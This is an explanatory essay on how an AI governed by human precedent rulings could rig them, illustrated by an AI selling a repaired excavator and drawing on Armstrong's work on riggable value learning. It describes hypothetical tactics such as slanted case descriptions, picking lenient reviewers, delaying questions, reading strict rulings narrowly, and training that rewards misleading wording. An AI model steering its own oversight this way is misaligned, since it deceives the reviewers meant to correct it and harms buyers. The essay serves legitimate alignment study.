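# How an AI could manipulate the precedents that bind it

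## What does it mean for an AI to be bound by precedent?

Precedent is the practice of settling a new case the way people settled earlier, similar ones. It is central to the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and many other countries, in which a court's decision constrains courts that later hear similar cases. Since 2023, several researchers in AI alignment, the field of making AI systems act as people want, have proposed guiding AI in a similar way. People would rule on particular cases, and the AI would follow those rulings in similar cases.

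The proposal is attractive because concrete decisions leave less room for interpretation than broad principles do. But an AI that works on its own for long stretches may have to decide when to ask for a ruling, how to describe the case to the person who rules, and later whether an old ruling covers a new situation. Through these decisions, it could shape the constraints that bind it.

### Following, distinguishing, overruling

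*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) starts from an old dictionary definition of a precedent as an earlier case that people may take as an example or a rule for later ones. Lawyers usually find the rule in the holding, the part of a decision that states the legal result, and the example in the facts, although Caputo warns that the two are hard to separate. For an AI, the basic unit is a ruling, which is a human reviewer's decision on whether the AI may do a particular thing in a particular case. A ruling becomes a precedent when the AI must follow it in later cases that are similar in relevant ways.

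The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used an example to show why rules need rulings. A town council forbids vehicles in the park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, and extra definitions only add more words to dispute. Caputo (2024) explains in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* that, in Hart's account, decisions resolve doubts that definitions cannot. Someone settles one doubtful case, the next decision-maker has to take that decision into account, and over time the accumulated decisions establish what the rule permits.

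Suppose a court allows bicycles because they are slow. A later court follows this precedent if it allows tricycles for the same reason. A court distinguishes the precedent when it declines to apply the ruling because the new case differs in a way that matters. For example, it might decline to apply the bicycle ruling to an electric motorbike because the motorbike is fast. The bicycle ruling still stands, but it doesn't cover fast vehicles. A court with the authority to overrule the precedent can declare it wrong, and from then on it binds nobody.

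Precedent has force of its own only when it binds people who disagree with it, a point Caputo takes from the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah. A judge who would have reached the same result anyway isn't really constrained. But this force has limits, and in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) the US Supreme Court overruled its abortion precedents. The majority called adherence to precedent a norm but "not an inexorable command", while the dissenters accused the majority of abandoning a principle central to the rule of law.

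Following precedent depends on judging which cases are alike. Any two cases are similar and different in endless ways, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, so somebody has to decide which similarities count.

### What researchers have proposed and built

AI companies mostly steer their models with written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have and is used directly in their training. The trouble with principles is that the model has to work out what they mean. Caputo reports that researchers who trained a model on little more than an instruction to do what is good for humanity acknowledged that the AI had to interpret it.

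In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed filling the gap with a store of judged cases. They tried the process on legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts named the features that would change their view of a good answer, such as whether children use the product. GPT-4, a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots), then rewrote the questions with those features varied. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The model produced one version in which the company's advertisers collect no data, another in which they collect it separately, and a third in which they share it with the company. In the last stage, paid members of the public rate five styles of answer to each case, from flat refusal to specific advice, and fix cases that make no sense.

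In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025; first version 2023) went further and built a system that decides cases. For each new case, software retrieves the past cases whose text is closest in meaning (15 in the main experiment). The decision-maker, a person or an LLM, marks each as a precedent or not applicable, without having to say why. The outcomes of the chosen precedents then determine the decision.

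Chen and Zhang's experiment compared precedent with written guidelines in five groups: three Reddit communities deciding whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of raters judging the toxicity of social media posts. Accuracy was measured against each group's own recorded judgements. In four groups, decisions were more accurate with precedent, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when an LLM did. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, a forum with lenient moderation, the gains were not statistically significant for either people or the LLM.

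The human participants also gave a free final answer after reading and sorting the same retrieved cases. In the four groups where precedent had helped, these free answers were not significantly more accurate than answers based on guidelines. Oddly, on r/AmItheAsshole, only the free answers beat the guidelines. In most groups, then, reading past cases was not enough to improve accuracy; the gain appeared when the selected cases dictated the answer.

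That finding means that much depends on which precedent is selected. Chen and Zhang calculated how accurate the decisions would be if someone always picked the best available precedent, and accuracy came closer to perfect as the number of retrieved cases grew. When the retrieved cases point both ways, a selector with an interest in the outcome could pick one that supports the answer it prefers. The LLM in the experiment had no such interest. It judged other people's comments, comparing the new case with one old case at a time and keeping no memory between comparisons.

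Caputo's two papers are proposals. In the 2024 version, people choose a principle such as fairness, an LLM generates situations where it might apply, and the same people say which applications match what they meant. When people who chose different principles agree on a case, they have what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that they share a result but not a reason for it. Caputo also criticises the use of experts in *Case Repositories*, because experts narrow in advance the features along which cases can differ. According to the 2026 essay, most of which dates from spring 2024, nobody had yet used the case-based approach to train or align an LLM.

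AI companies have also shown interest in precedent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's published rulebook for its models to a constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance and needs explicit rulings alongside it. The rulebook contains short worked examples, usually a hard request near a boundary with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable reply starts on the plan, while the unacceptable one opens with ethical questions.

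At Anthropic, the idea has gone no further than a remark. In February, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, whether Claude's Constitution might acquire case law. Amanda Askell, the document's primary author, said it could be useful to record a situation, how Anthropic thinks Claude should have reasoned through it, and how Claude actually did. When Frazier asked who sits on the court, Askell described an ordinary company process in which teams consult experts and many of the hard decisions go to Askell or more senior people.

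| Source | Status | Who selects the cases | Who rules on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Process for building a case store, partly tried out | Researchers choose the first cases, experts name the features to vary, an LLM writes the variants | Members of the public |
| Chen and Zhang | Working prototype, tested in experiments | Researchers sample existing data, software retrieves the nearest cases | Moderators and raters, in the past; a person or an LLM judges which of their decisions apply |
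| Caputo | Proposal | An LLM generates cases from principles that users choose | The users |
| OpenAI | Worked examples in use | The company | The company |
| Askell's remark | Idea | Left open | Left open; Anthropic staff decide hard cases today |

None of these involves an AI raising its own question partway through a job because it needs the answer to continue.

### A ruling on a used excavator

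AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make that situation likely. Suppose an AI sells used machinery for a client, including an excavator whose hydraulic pump failed two years ago. A mechanic rebuilt the pump, and the excavator has run without trouble since. An interested buyer has not asked about repairs. May the AI stay silent about the failure?

An instruction to be honest means the AI may not deny the repair if the buyer asks. The law also supports this. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says that an AI designed to respect legal rules would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product, whether or not those rules formally apply to it. It is less clear whether the AI may stay silent if the buyer doesn't ask, much like the case of the bicycle in the park. Reviewer A, who is lenient, holds that a seller need not volunteer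 the history of a machine that works, while Reviewer B, who is strict, holds that a buyer should hear about anything likely to affect the price. Both views are defensible, but the AI will go on to sell many more repaired machines, and the precedent it obtains now will govern those sales too.

The process starts when the AI notices that no existing precedent covers the case. In a court, the person with a grievance is usually the one who notices. The buyer of the excavator knows nothing about the pump and cannot complain, so if the AI treats the matter as routine, nobody else will raise it.

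Next the AI decides whether and when to ask. Kolt and colleagues point out that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification. The matter is unsettled for AI, and Askell told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the constitution may need to be more precise about when an agent on a long task should check in with a person. An AI could exploit that latitude by putting off asking about the excavator, waiting for a machine with nothing worse than a replaced fan belt, getting permission to stay silent about the belt, and then treating that permission as covering the excavator.

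If the AI does ask, it writes a submission, which contains the request for a ruling and a description of the case. It might describe a working excavator with a rebuilt pump that the buyer is free to inspect. Or it might describe the same excavator as having a pump that has already failed once, which the buyer doesn't know. Both descriptions are accurate, but they tend to lead to different rulings, and the reviewer sees only one.

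The next step is routing, the choice of which reviewer receives the submission. The AI can't influence this choice if the system assigns reviewers at random. But if the AI can pick the reviewer, or send its question when only reviewer A is on duty, it has some control over how lenient the answer will be.

The reviewer gives a ruling, and the system stores it with the facts and, ideally, the reasons. These facts normally come from the AI's submission, because the reviewer had no others, so the AI's wording becomes part of the precedent.

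Some months later the AI is selling a wheel loader with a welded repair to a crack in its frame. It finds the excavator ruling and has to decide whether the two cases are relevantly alike. If reviewer A allowed silence, the AI can follow the ruling, since this too is an old repair to a working machine and the buyer has not asked. If reviewer B required disclosure, the AI can distinguish the ruling by arguing that a frame is not a pump and that a buyer can see a weld. Either argument might pass on its own. But an AI that reads lenient rulings broadly and strict ones narrowly will end up with more freedom than its reviewers meant to give it.

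Courts divide these jobs among different people. The parties contest each other's account of the facts, the court's procedures assign the judge, and a different judge may later decide how broadly the ruling applies. In the machinery example, a single AI could do everything except give the ruling. The AI also asks for the ruling before it acts, so the ruling resembles an advisory opinion, which is a court's answer to a legal question that no actual dispute has raised. Caputo notes that US federal courts may not issue advisory opinions, a ban meant to avoid groundless rulemaking.

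### Manipulation, accident and open argument

People have been suspicious of reasoning from cases for centuries. Feng and colleagues trace this way of reasoning to casuistry, which theologians and lawyers used between the 14th and 17th centuries to judge each case by its circumstances. They note that modern scholars rejected casuistry for its "potentially manipulative qualities". Applying this charge to AI requires some care, because every submission is supposed to influence the reviewer.

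An AI manipulates its precedents when it chooses how to describe a case, who reviews it, when to raise it or how to read an old ruling in order to influence what it will be allowed to do later, and when the method depends on the reviewer not noticing. The AI could have a motive to do this, since silence about the pump may get the client a higher price and the AI's training may reward it for high prices.

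Accidental bias can distort the precedents just as badly. Caputo raises the possibility that an LLM asked to illustrate a principle will produce mostly typical cases, because such models lean towards likely outputs. The lack of unusual cases would skew a body of precedent without favouring anyone. Similarly, the AI might leave the pump out of its submission merely because the sales listings in its training data seldom mention repairs. One way to distinguish bias from manipulation is to change what the omission achieves. If the reviewers became more permissive on hearing that a professional had overhauled a machine, a manipulative AI would begin to mention the repair, while an AI with a habit of omission would still leave it out.

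This test is based on behaviour and does not require proof of intent, a concept that Kolt and colleagues doubt fits AI systems. It does leave an awkward case in between, where training might reward whatever descriptions happened to win lenient rulings until the AI produced them by default. New reviewers would not change the habit at once, but further training under them would. The training process would then be pushing rulings towards leniency without any plan on the AI's part, and the buyers would be no better off than if the AI had planned it.

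An AI can instead argue openly for a different rule. If it considers reviewer B too strict, it can name the ruling, give its reasons, include the facts that count against its argument, and ask someone with the authority to overrule B to reconsider. Meanwhile, it keeps telling buyers about repairs. This doesn't require concealment, whereas sending the question to reviewer A because A is lenient works only as long as nobody asks why A received it. Askell accepts a similar constraint at Anthropic, telling Rozenshtein and colleagues that the company should change direction by publishing a change to the constitution's text, not by quietly reinterpreting it.

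An AI can bias the precedents that bind it even if it is open in every request it makes. If it contests every strict ruling and never a lenient one, the precedents will gradually shift in its favour, and a reviewer who sees one request at a time cannot detect the pattern.

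## Why would an AI try to influence the rulings that bind it?

An AI that asks for a ruling can often guess the answer, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explained why this gives it a reason to interfere. Programmers can't easily write down everything an agent should value, so some researchers have suggested that it learn its values while it works, partly by asking people. But the agent already has some values when it asks. If it can predict the answer, it can predict how the answer will change its behaviour and judge that change by its current values. It may then avoid the question, or word it to get a different answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. Learning on the job makes the problem worse, because the agent's current values direct its work and so have many chances to affect what it learns.

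The agents in the paper are mathematical idealisations, but a footnote lists what a capable agent might do in practice. It could choose which people to ask which questions, or ask when a respondent is tired or especially alert. It could use vague language, or exploit words that it and its respondents understand differently. It could ask leading questions or invent hypothetical cases to get the response it wants. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

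The same footnote mentions the trolley problem. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person than to pushing a person in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple examples can pick the example that generalises the way it wants. A precedent is such an example, so permission to stay silent about a fan belt could end up covering silence about an excavator's pump.

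### Cake or Death

Armstrong works out the incentive in a thought experiment named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which it ought to do, and the answer will settle the matter. Two utility functions, which score how good outcomes are, represent the possibilities. One gives a point per cake and the other a point per death.

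If the agent doesn't ask, it stays undecided. One cake is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent causes three deaths.

If the agent asks, it will either be told "cake" and bake one cake, or be told "death" and cause three deaths. A carelessly designed agent scores both outcomes by its present, undecided values, which make the cake worth 0.5 and the deaths worth 1.5. Asking then averages 1, less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so it doesn't ask. The mistake is to judge later actions by values that the agent will no longer hold. If it scores each outcome by the values it will have at that point, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3. Asking then averages 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

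This repair fails once the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then certainly lead it to make one cake, worth 1, whereas if it doesn't ask, it remains undecided and values causing three deaths at 1.5. So it deliberately stays ignorant, which Armstrong likens to plausible deniability. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would scheme to get the question answered, even if that meant accepting losses elsewhere.

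Armstrong's remedy comes from probability theory. A person who knows that tomorrow they will think rain likely should think it likely today. More exactly, the average of someone's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal their present probability. Armstrong applies the same requirement to values:

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)) for every utility function u and every action a

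C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. The left side is the probability the agent expects to assign to C(u) after taking action a, and the right side is the probability it assigns now. Armstrong calls this equality conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn a lot under it. Asking can move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, if the agent considers both moves equally likely. But if it already knows the answer will be "cake", it must raise the probability to 1 at once, so it gains nothing by not asking.

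This first version of the formula can still let the agent avoid information that combines facts with values. Suppose one of the two products, cake and death, is easy to make and the other is hard, so the agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. It will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to score 1.5 by making three of the easy product, which has an even chance of being the good one. If it knows that a reliable source is about to tell it that the good product is the hard one, it will avoid the source, because after hearing this it would make a single item and score only 1. This doesn't break the formula, because the agent doesn't yet know which product is hard, so cake and death each still have an expected probability of one half of being the good one.

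The full version therefore adds a condition on any fact h, such as the fact that cake is easy:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Reviewers could easily give mixed rulings of this kind. Reviewer B might require disclosure of exactly those repairs that would lower the price. An AI that doesn't yet know which repairs those are may expect to keep quiet about as many repairs as before, but it will have to disclose every repair where silence would have kept the price higher. This gives it a reason to avoid reviewer B that someone who only counted strict and lenient rulings would miss.

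Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and warned that it might be too strong to be useful.

### Choosing a career by choosing a parent

Five years later, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave a more general account. It covers agents that learn a reward function, a rule that scores everything that happens during the agent's run. The learning process takes the full record of the agent's actions and observations and returns a reward function, or probabilities for several. If the agent maximises the function while still learning it, people's feedback becomes another thing for it to optimise.

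A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift the average result by choosing its actions. It is unriggable if the average result is the same whatever the agent does. In symbols, the sum

Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

must not depend on π. Here h is a complete record, π is the agent's policy for choosing actions, and e(h) is the average reward function that the process returns for that record. The same must hold from every point partway through the run.

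Being uninfluenceable is a stricter property. It means that the result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. The record h affects the reward function R only by revealing which environment the agent is in.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals what both already think.

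Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and that the child can't predict their answers. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, even though the child doesn't know which parent would give which answer. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey likened an unriggable process to a medical treatment that has no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment that has no effect on any individual.

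A chess example in the 2020 paper shows how an agent can exploit this difference. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Either way, the goal is for white to win half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

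Riggable processes have a worse defect, because the agent may give up reward to rig them. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career results. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get from asking the father. Yet judged by either reward function alone, asking the father was better (10 against 9 for a banker, and 1 against 0 for a doctor). Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

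Rohin Shah gave an everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter in May 2020. Sandra, a student, ought to start a project today whatever the deadline is. But she knows that her teacher, Trisha, would make it due this week if asked directly. So Sandra spends today getting a later deadline, by asking whether the project is due next week or the week after.

The main theorem links rigging to this kind of waste. A process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the structure of the process and changes only which reward functions its results stand for. So an unriggable process never leads to this waste, but a riggable one can, depending on which reward functions its results stand for.

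### Four runs in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on the career example, in a grid of twelve squares. Money lies north of the starting square and a stethoscope lies south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent remains half banker and half doctor. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A second agent, the counterfactual agent, used what the mother would say as its standard from the start.

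| What the parents would answer | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking anyone | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent's answer equally likely to be either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
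| Parents always agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first run, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only once she has given it, so the agent wastes 0.4 points walking over to get it. In the second run, it knows that either parent would make it a doctor, so it avoids both and credits itself with half the value of the money, although by the correct standard it has earned nothing and lost a step.

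In the third run, the agent asks the father because he is closer, not to get a particular answer. In half the cases, the parents disagree and it follows the wrong one. An AI that always sent its submissions to whichever reviewer answered fastest would make the same mistake, even if it had no desire for lenient rulings.

### From parents to reviewers

The same problem arises if we replace the parents with two reviewers, A and B. Suppose the AI earns 10 for selling a repaired machine without telling the buyer about the repair, and 1 for selling it after telling them. If the AI knows that A allows silence and B doesn't, and it controls which reviewer gets the question, it can choose its own rule. Precedent makes that choice more valuable, because the ruling also covers later sales. With 50 similar machines to sell after the excavator, getting A instead of B is worth 9 × 51 = 459 to the AI. If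 A is away this week and storage until next week costs 20, the AI will wait for A. This is a sacrifice with certainty, because under either rule the client would have done better if the AI had sold today.

In Cake or Death, the agent's preferred answer depends on which product is easier to make. The AI's preference is more predictable when the ruling is about what it may do. A strict ruling can lower the best result available to the AI, but a lenient one can't, because it leaves the AI free to tell the buyer anyway. An AI that cares only about sales will therefore never prefer the strict ruling.

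Whether an AI benefits from refusing to ask for a ruling depends on what it may do in the meantime. If it may stay silent until someone forbids it, it has a reason not to ask, like the agent that took the money. If it must tell buyers until someone permits silence, it gains nothing by refusing to ask, but it has more reason to look for a lenient reviewer.

An AI can also seek permission after it has acted. In *Reward function learning*, an earlier post by Armstrong, a robot can cook pizzas or do the washing, and a lever determines which of the two earns reward. The robot's best plan is to cook first and push the lever to "cooking" afterwards. The push earns no reward itself and only justifies what the robot has already done. Similarly, an AI allowed to seek rulings after the fact could sell the excavator without asking and then look for a reviewer to approve the sale.

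An AI can rig even some rules that sound careful. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the 2020 paper, illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it has a proper learning process, though perhaps one that learns the wrong thing. If it must first make sure which guard is truthful and accept only that guard's answer, it controls when it becomes sure. When it expects the truthful guard to give an inconvenient answer, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the time to force that guard to answer differently. A rule that a precedent binds the AI only once the AI is certain it applies would have the same weakness.

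### Two cures and their price

Armstrong's 2015 paper offers a way to remove the motive, called indifference. It started as an answer to the problem of the off switch. An AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to disable the switch first, so Armstrong proposed adjusting its utility function until shutdown counts as exactly as good as carrying on. The same trick works when an agent's values change from u to v. At the moment of change, the agent's score becomes

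v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

plus any constants left from earlier changes. The second term cancels whatever the agent expects to gain under its new values, and the third pays it what it would have expected under the old ones. For the third term to mean anything the change must have some chance of failing, so the signal passes through a random event with a minute chance of blocking it for good.

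Suppose the AI works under the lenient rule, with 51 sales worth 510 ahead of it. A strict ruling would reduce their value to 51. Under indifference, the AI subtracts 51 from its score and adds 510 when that ruling arrives, so it expects 510 either way and has no reason to prevent the ruling. After the ruling, it pursues sales under the strict rule.

But Armstrong points out an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the process either, and might take the off switch apart if it needed the materials. An indifferent AI would have no reason to ask for rulings. Programmers could add a preference for asking, which would disturb the agent's indifference, though Armstrong argues that they could at least estimate by how much. The agent would also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. For example, while the lenient rule still held, it might sign a contract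 forbidding it to tell any future buyer about repairs, in return for a trivial discount on storage.

The 2020 paper proposes the same solution that the counterfactual agent used in the grid. The designers choose a default policy in advance and define the correct reward function as whatever the learning process would have returned if the agent had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. That agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing.

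In the excavator case, the binding ruling might be the one a randomly chosen reviewer would have given after reading the mechanic's own account of the repair. The AI could still choose its words or its reviewer, but these choices would no longer affect what it is allowed to do.

The construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the process isn't necessarily a good one. *Reward function learning* notes that a robot could be set to obey an infant who answers at random, or to find out what an adult wants and do the opposite, and both processes would be uninfluenceable. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* added the example of an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. The agent can't influence that goal, but it has a reason to drug the teacher. Similarly, an AI with the fixed goal of pleasing its reviewers could manipulate them without rigging the learning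 process.

The 2020 paper's conclusion describes a more basic limit. Designers have to settle in advance what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. People adopt precedent so that they can add rulings as new cases come up. A working system of precedent is therefore almost certain to be riggable to some degree, and its designers can only try to limit the rigging. *Reward function learning* suggests that a little rigging may be worth tolerating for the sake of other qualities, and calls for research on measuring and controlling it.

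### Is a ruling evidence or authority?

Some researchers consider the problem a symptom of poor design. An article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and other subjects, describes a robot that has to deliver an item and thinks it 60% likely that the user wants it at home and 40% likely at the office. A simple algorithm makes the robot act on its best guess, so it heads home. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user could see the robot and correct it. The robot takes a detour to avoid this, because it currently calculates that a correction would lower its score. The article doesn't treat this as a serious obstacle. The robot could learn that users dislike being avoided, just as it learns their other preferences. Or its designers could permanently define its goal as whatever the user really wants, and let it treat the user's words as evidence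 about that.

In the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), a commenter argued for the second fix. Suppose the AI assumes that people have fixed preferences and that these preferences cause what people say. If it pressures someone into saying "death" and understands that the pressure produced the word, it learns nothing about the person's preferences. If it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to apply pressure. The commenter couldn't construct an agent that reasoned this way and still manipulated people. In the commenter's view, manipulation would appear only if designers told the AI directly how to react to people's words or made its goal depend on its own actions, and the commenter saw no reason for them to do either.

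Armstrong replied that most actual proposals do something of the kind. A learner with a poor model of people can also behave like a manipulator. If it assumes that people always act rationally, and someone at gunpoint says they are happy, it will conclude that people enjoy being threatened.

Shah made a related objection in 2020. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows, and the AI infers it from what the human does. Because the function is fixed, an AI that plays optimally has to respect conservation of expected evidence, so it can't rig anything. Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) with the example of medical consent. A patient's consent is evidence that an operation would help, but it is also part of what makes the operation acceptable. An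 AI that needs consent will therefore try to obtain it, and somebody has to define which kinds of persuasion are legitimate.

Shah and Armstrong disagreed less than this suggests. Shah had claimed only that the best policy wouldn't rig learning relative to the AI's starting assumptions, and he accepted that bad assumptions would cause other kinds of trouble. Armstrong admitted that he had misread the objection, but warned that an AI can look like an ordinary learner even when its learning process is entirely riggable, as when it starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates according to what the programmer says.

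An AI's reason to influence a ruling depends largely on whether it treats the ruling as evidence that an act is acceptable or as consent that makes the act acceptable. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that silence about the pump is acceptable. Reviewer A permits silence in 90% of cases where it is acceptable and in 80% of cases where it isn't. Reviewer B permits it in 50% and 5% of those cases. If the AI treats rulings as evidence, permission from A raises its confidence only to 53%, while permission from B raises it to 91%. Averaged over the possible rulings, its confidence after asking is still 50% with either reviewer, so it can't expect to become more confident by picking A. But if any permission is enough, an AI that wants to stay silent should pick A, who grants permission 85% of the time, while B grants it only 27.5% of the time.

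So the critics are right about an AI that treats rulings only as evidence. But such an AI isn't bound by precedent in Atiyah's sense, since it may disregard a ruling it disagrees with. If the AI started out 95% confident that silence was acceptable, a refusal from B would lower its confidence only to 91%, and it might well keep selling in silence. A ruling can stop the AI regardless of its opinion only if the ruling has authority, and that authority makes a convenient ruling worth obtaining.

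Designers could combine the two by giving authority to the ruling that a typical, fully informed reviewer would give. An actual ruling would then be evidence of this hypothetical one. Permission from a lenient reviewer who knew only some of the facts would count for little, and the AI would still have to obey a rule it disagreed with. But somebody has to estimate the hypothetical ruling, and if the AI does, it regains much of its freedom.

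### An AI that shares the purpose of the rulings

In all these models, the agent prefers one answer to another, but a well-trained AI might have no such preference. One of the people who wrote Claude's constitution distinguishes between a constitution as law and a constitution as character. An AI that follows its constitution as law aims only to do what the document requires, as some process interprets it, so its behaviour changes when the document does. When the constitution is treated as character, training shapes the AI until it holds the values itself, so that it is honest because it values honesty. Anthropic currently trains Claude in this second way, though the same writer considers the choice still open.

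A law-following AI treats a ruling as the final authority on what it may do. If it cared only about obeying, it would have little reason to prefer one ruling to another. But people also give it work, such as selling machinery, and the rulings limit how it can do that work. It could influence the rulings without breaking any, just as a company can obey every tax law and still lobby for lower taxes.

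By contrast, an AI that shares the purpose of the rulings doesn't want buyers to be misled about the excavator, so it has no use for permission to stay silent and no reason to hide the pump from the reviewer. It would want reviewers to hear about the repair, since a badly informed ruling might mislead buyers later.

This protection can fail in two ways. First, the AI may share the purpose only approximately. It may care about closing sales as well as about buyers, and when the two conflict, it again has a motive to influence the rulings. Second, an AI with values of its own may try to protect them. Suppose it believes strongly in disclosure and expects reviewer A to permit silence. It might send every submission to B and describe each repair as alarmingly as the facts allow. Its motive is kinder, but it is still steering the rulings. It resembles the careless agent in Cake or Death, which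 judged its future actions by its present values.

So the AI would also need to value letting its reviewers decide, even when it expects them to decide wrongly. This resembles the first fix in the Arbital article, in which the robot learns that its user doesn't want to be avoided. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution gives more weight to not undermining legitimate human oversight than to Claude's other ethical values. That priority mainly concerns people's ability to correct the model or shut it down. The wording of a submission about an excavator is a much smaller matter, and an AI could easily fail to see it as a question of oversight.

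### How training could produce the behaviour without a plan

Training can also produce this behaviour in a system that, unlike the agents discussed so far, never works out the consequences of asking. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) describes such optimisation as a search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people want. On this description, the system doesn't need to understand why a policy scores well.

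Suppose developers train a sales AI on thousands of practice sales and reward it according to the price it gets. The wording of its submissions varies slightly by chance, so some mention "a rebuilt pump" and others "a pump that failed". Reviewers permit silence 80% of the time after the first wording and 40% of the time after the second. If permission leads to a reward of 10 and refusal to a reward of 1, the first wording averages a reward of 8.2 and the second 4.6. In a simplified version of training, each wording becomes more or less common in proportion to its average reward. Starting from equal shares, the first wording makes up about 95% of submissions after five rounds. The AI develops this habit without any theory about its reviewers or view about buyers, and will take it into its work after training.

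Shah's explanation of the 2020 paper in the Alignment Newsletter fits this case well. Shah imagines a robot that infers Alice's tastes from what she eats. Alice prefers apples, and the robot finds apples easier to grip than bananas. If its training rewards it for satisfying whatever tastes it infers, it will learn to throw away the bananas so that Alice eats an apple and it can infer that she likes apples. The inference happens to be correct, but the robot would have reached it whatever Alice preferred. Shah blames the developers' choice to train the part that acts but leave the rule for drawing conclusions fixed, which led the acting part to learn to trick it.

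A system of precedent could easily be built the same way, with the AI improving in every round of training while the reviewers and the rule for applying their decisions stay the same. Shah suggests training both parts. For precedent, this might mean showing reviewers how earlier descriptions misled them and letting them revise the resulting rulings. But reviewers learn slowly, and an AI can go through many practice cases before the reviewers notice anything.

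*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, points out that an agent can reliably choose reward over completing its task without explicitly representing reward. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a 2025 post about AI that learns mainly by trial and error, predicts the same callous behaviour whether or not the system thinks explicitly about its reward.

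A discussion under that post gives a reason for doubt. Language models get many of their tendencies from pretraining, in which they learn to predict human text, and reinforcement learning then strengthens some of those tendencies over others. A model that learned ordinary honesty from that text might describe the pump fairly despite some pressure not to. How long that honesty lasts depends on how much of the later training rewards results that a lenient ruling makes easier. Developers could remove the pressure by rewarding the AI equally for sales with and without disclosure, but they would have to know in advance that disclosure was the issue, and people turn to rulings because they can't foresee every such issue.

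## How much can the description of a case decide the ruling?

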